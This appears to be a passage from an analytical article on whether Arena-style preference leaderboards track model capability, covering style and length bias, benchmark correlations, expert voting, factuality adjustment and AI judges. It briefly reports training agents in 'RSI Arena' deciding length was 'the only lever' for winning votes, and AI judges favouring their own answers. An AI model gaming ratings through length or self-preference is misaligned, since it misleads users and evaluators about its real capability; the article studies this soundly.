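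Whether adjusting a ranking for style brings it closer to capability depends on why style and votes are correlated. The adjustment removes a bias if people like bold text whatever it says, but it removes part of better models' real advantage if those models also write longer and better organised answers. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question on which a model sets out its steps, making the answer both longer and more accurate. Telling these explanations apart would take an experiment that changes only the presentation of answers, because votes on ordinary answers are not enough.

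### Why votes might track capability, and why they might not

The best argument for arena ratings is that visitors bring their own problems. They know what they wanted, and developers have no fixed list of questions to prepare for. Scored benchmarks can also miss ability that users would notice. One assistant in *RSI Arena* scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, because 1,504 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the scoring program needed. Another had the best score on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, but voters ranked it eighth of ten, penalising a real fault. It often used up its token limit on hidden reasoning and left people with a short or forced answer.

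Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, supports this view with a demand model fitted to Arena data. He attributes 61% of the average user's welfare gain, and 71% of the gain for coding, to improvements in model intelligence. If voters responded mainly to presentation, intelligence should account for much less.

The opposing argument is that many visitors have little to judge an answer by except how it reads, because they cannot check it or because every leading model can handle their question. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries, rather than performance on long tasks with real consequences. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, crowdworkers, experts and AI judges compared answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than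 answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

*RSI Arena* also provides evidence for this side. In its first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. When the training agents received these votes as feedback, one concluded that length was "the only lever".

### Agreement with scored benchmarks

Comparing arena ratings with benchmark scores suggests that both arguments are partly right. *What Wins a Vote?* compared three versions of the French ranking with scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and FrontierMath, which tests advanced mathematics. Neither uses arena votes. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

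| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The raw ranking agrees fairly well with the broad index, so preference contains information about capability. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks in the study. None of these drops was statistically clear, but they don't support the idea that a style-controlled ranking is a purer measure of ability. The comparison with the broad index also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the models that style control moved most on the live leaderboard.

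In *RSI Arena*, benchmark progress correlated with human ratings at 0.73 in the first round. After the agents had trained on the votes, its correlation with style-controlled ratings was only 0.30. With ten assistants, a drop of this size could easily be chance. The changes between rounds are more informative. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 rating points relative to NVIDIA's version but closed only another 4% of the benchmark gap. Its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Some of the rating gain probably reflected better answers, since very short answers are often incomplete.

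Correlations also depend on the set of models, for the same reason as variance shares. A ranking can separate strong models from weak ones and still put the best few in the wrong order. Epoch AI's *Models* listed six OpenAI models and four Anthropic models as the ten most capable in a snapshot taken before Gemini 4's release. Arena's top fifteen in November 2026 included no OpenAI model, although Arena had added GPT-6 Astra to the text leaderboard in September. The snapshot cannot show whether Gemini 4 deserves its first place, but it suggests that Arena's voters undervalue something OpenAI's models do well on benchmarks.

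Claude Fable 5 is another example. It ranked third on Epoch's index with 163 points, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 was outside the top ten, where the lowest score was 158. On Arena, Fable 5 had 1,504 points and Opus 4.6 had 1,503. If the difference on Epoch's index is real, everyday prompts hardly reveal it.

Small comparisons can mislead in either direction. *DR-Arena* (2026), an automated test of AI research assistants, found that two fixed research benchmarks correlated negatively with Arena's ratings for search. Its own ranking correlated at 0.94 with those ratings, but for only six models.

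### When experts vote

An arena can also recruit voters able to judge the content. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to compare AI answers to questions about scientific literature. The first 102 participants had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. A second expert agreed with the original verdict in 82% of a sample of comparisons. Experts who judged the same answers again at least two weeks later gave the same verdict in 94% of cases.

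Length influenced these voters less than it did voters on Chatbot Arena (a coefficient of 0.141, compared with about 0.25), although SciArena also removed formatting from the answers. They also favored answers with citations that supported the text (0.155) and penalized those with citations that were irrelevant or contradicted it (−0.154). On the general-purpose Search Arena, the coefficients were 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters there seem to have favored citations whether or not they were relevant.

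The ranking differed too. The table compares four models, with capability scores from Epoch AI:

| Model | Capability index | Place in SciArena, January 2026 | Place in Arena's text table, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 4 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 3 | 113 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 1 | 119 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 8 | 95 |

Arena ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro above both GPT-5 and o3, while the researchers and the index rank it below them. The index's intervals for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap, but in SciArena o3 led by 90 points with more than 1,000 votes for each model, far more than noise would explain. The researchers also disagree with the index, since they put o3 above Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the four on both the index and Arena. Explaining scientific papers is only one kind of capability, and a buyer with another use for the model may need different experts.

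### Arena's factuality adjustment

Arena (2026) launched a ranking on 14 July 2026 that combines preference with factual accuracy. To build it, Arena sampled about 130,000 text comparisons and extracted 1.3 million factual claims from the answers. AI search agents estimated the probability that each claim was true. For each comparison, the answer with the higher average probability wins, and a larger difference counts as a stronger win. The fit then finds the strengths that minimise

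(1 − w) × error on human votes + w × error on factuality results

The default weight w is 25%. Users have to switch the adjustment on, so it does not affect the default ranking.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality. As w rises, most of the top models lose points. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models gain points or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models lose points or stay level. This is direct evidence that a lead in preference need not mean more accurate answers, and it is consistent with the benchmark comparison for OpenAI.

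The adjusted ranking still does not measure capability directly. The adjustment covers only claims that the agents can check on the web, and their verdicts may be wrong. An answer without such claims cannot lose on factuality, so a model can do well by saying little. Human votes counter this, but how much depends on w, the weight on factuality. Suppose A has 1,510 points on preference and 1,440 on factuality, while B has 1,495 and 1,505. If the combined score is roughly a weighted average, raising w above about 19% moves B ahead of A without any change in either model.

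### AutoEval and other AI judges

On 30 July 2026, Arena also began publishing AutoEval scores for new models that do not yet have enough human votes. Arena trains a reward model, an AI system that predicts human preference, on millions of past votes. The new model answers real prompts from the arena, and the reward model compares the new model's answers with those of other models. The usual rating method then turns the predicted votes into a score.

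To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models that arrived later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. AutoEval picked the higher-rated model in over 90% of pairs more than 10 points apart, and in every pair more than 15 points apart. Arena treats models within 5 points of each other as statistically indistinguishable.

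This shows that voters' preferences are regular enough for a program to predict, but not that they track capability, because a reward model trained on votes also learns any preference voters have for long or cheerful answers. So when an AutoEval score agrees with a later human score, the two are not independent evidence.

General-purpose AI judges agree less with voters and have their own biases. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found an average Kendall correlation of 0.48 between an AI judge's rankings and Arena's human ranking, so the two agreed on the order of about 74% of pairs. In SciArena's test, the best AI judge agreed with the experts in only 65.1% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Arena (2026) found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans prefer them.

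### Checking a claim that A has overtaken B

1. Compare A and B over the same weeks, with the same vote filters and the same treatment of ties and style.
2. Use fresh votes from after both models' public release. Private tests can favour lucky variants, and an AutoEval score is a prediction of votes.
3. Report the lead with its margin of error, the probability that A is stronger and the expected vote share.
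4. Check whether frozen models moved at the same time, and whether the platform changed its interface or filters.
5. Hold the prompt mix fixed and look at the categories that matter to the reader. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led by 7 points overall but by only 1 on Arena's software prompts.
6. Look for scored tests, fact checks or expert judgments on the relevant tasks. Without them, the claim should say only that voters now prefer A.
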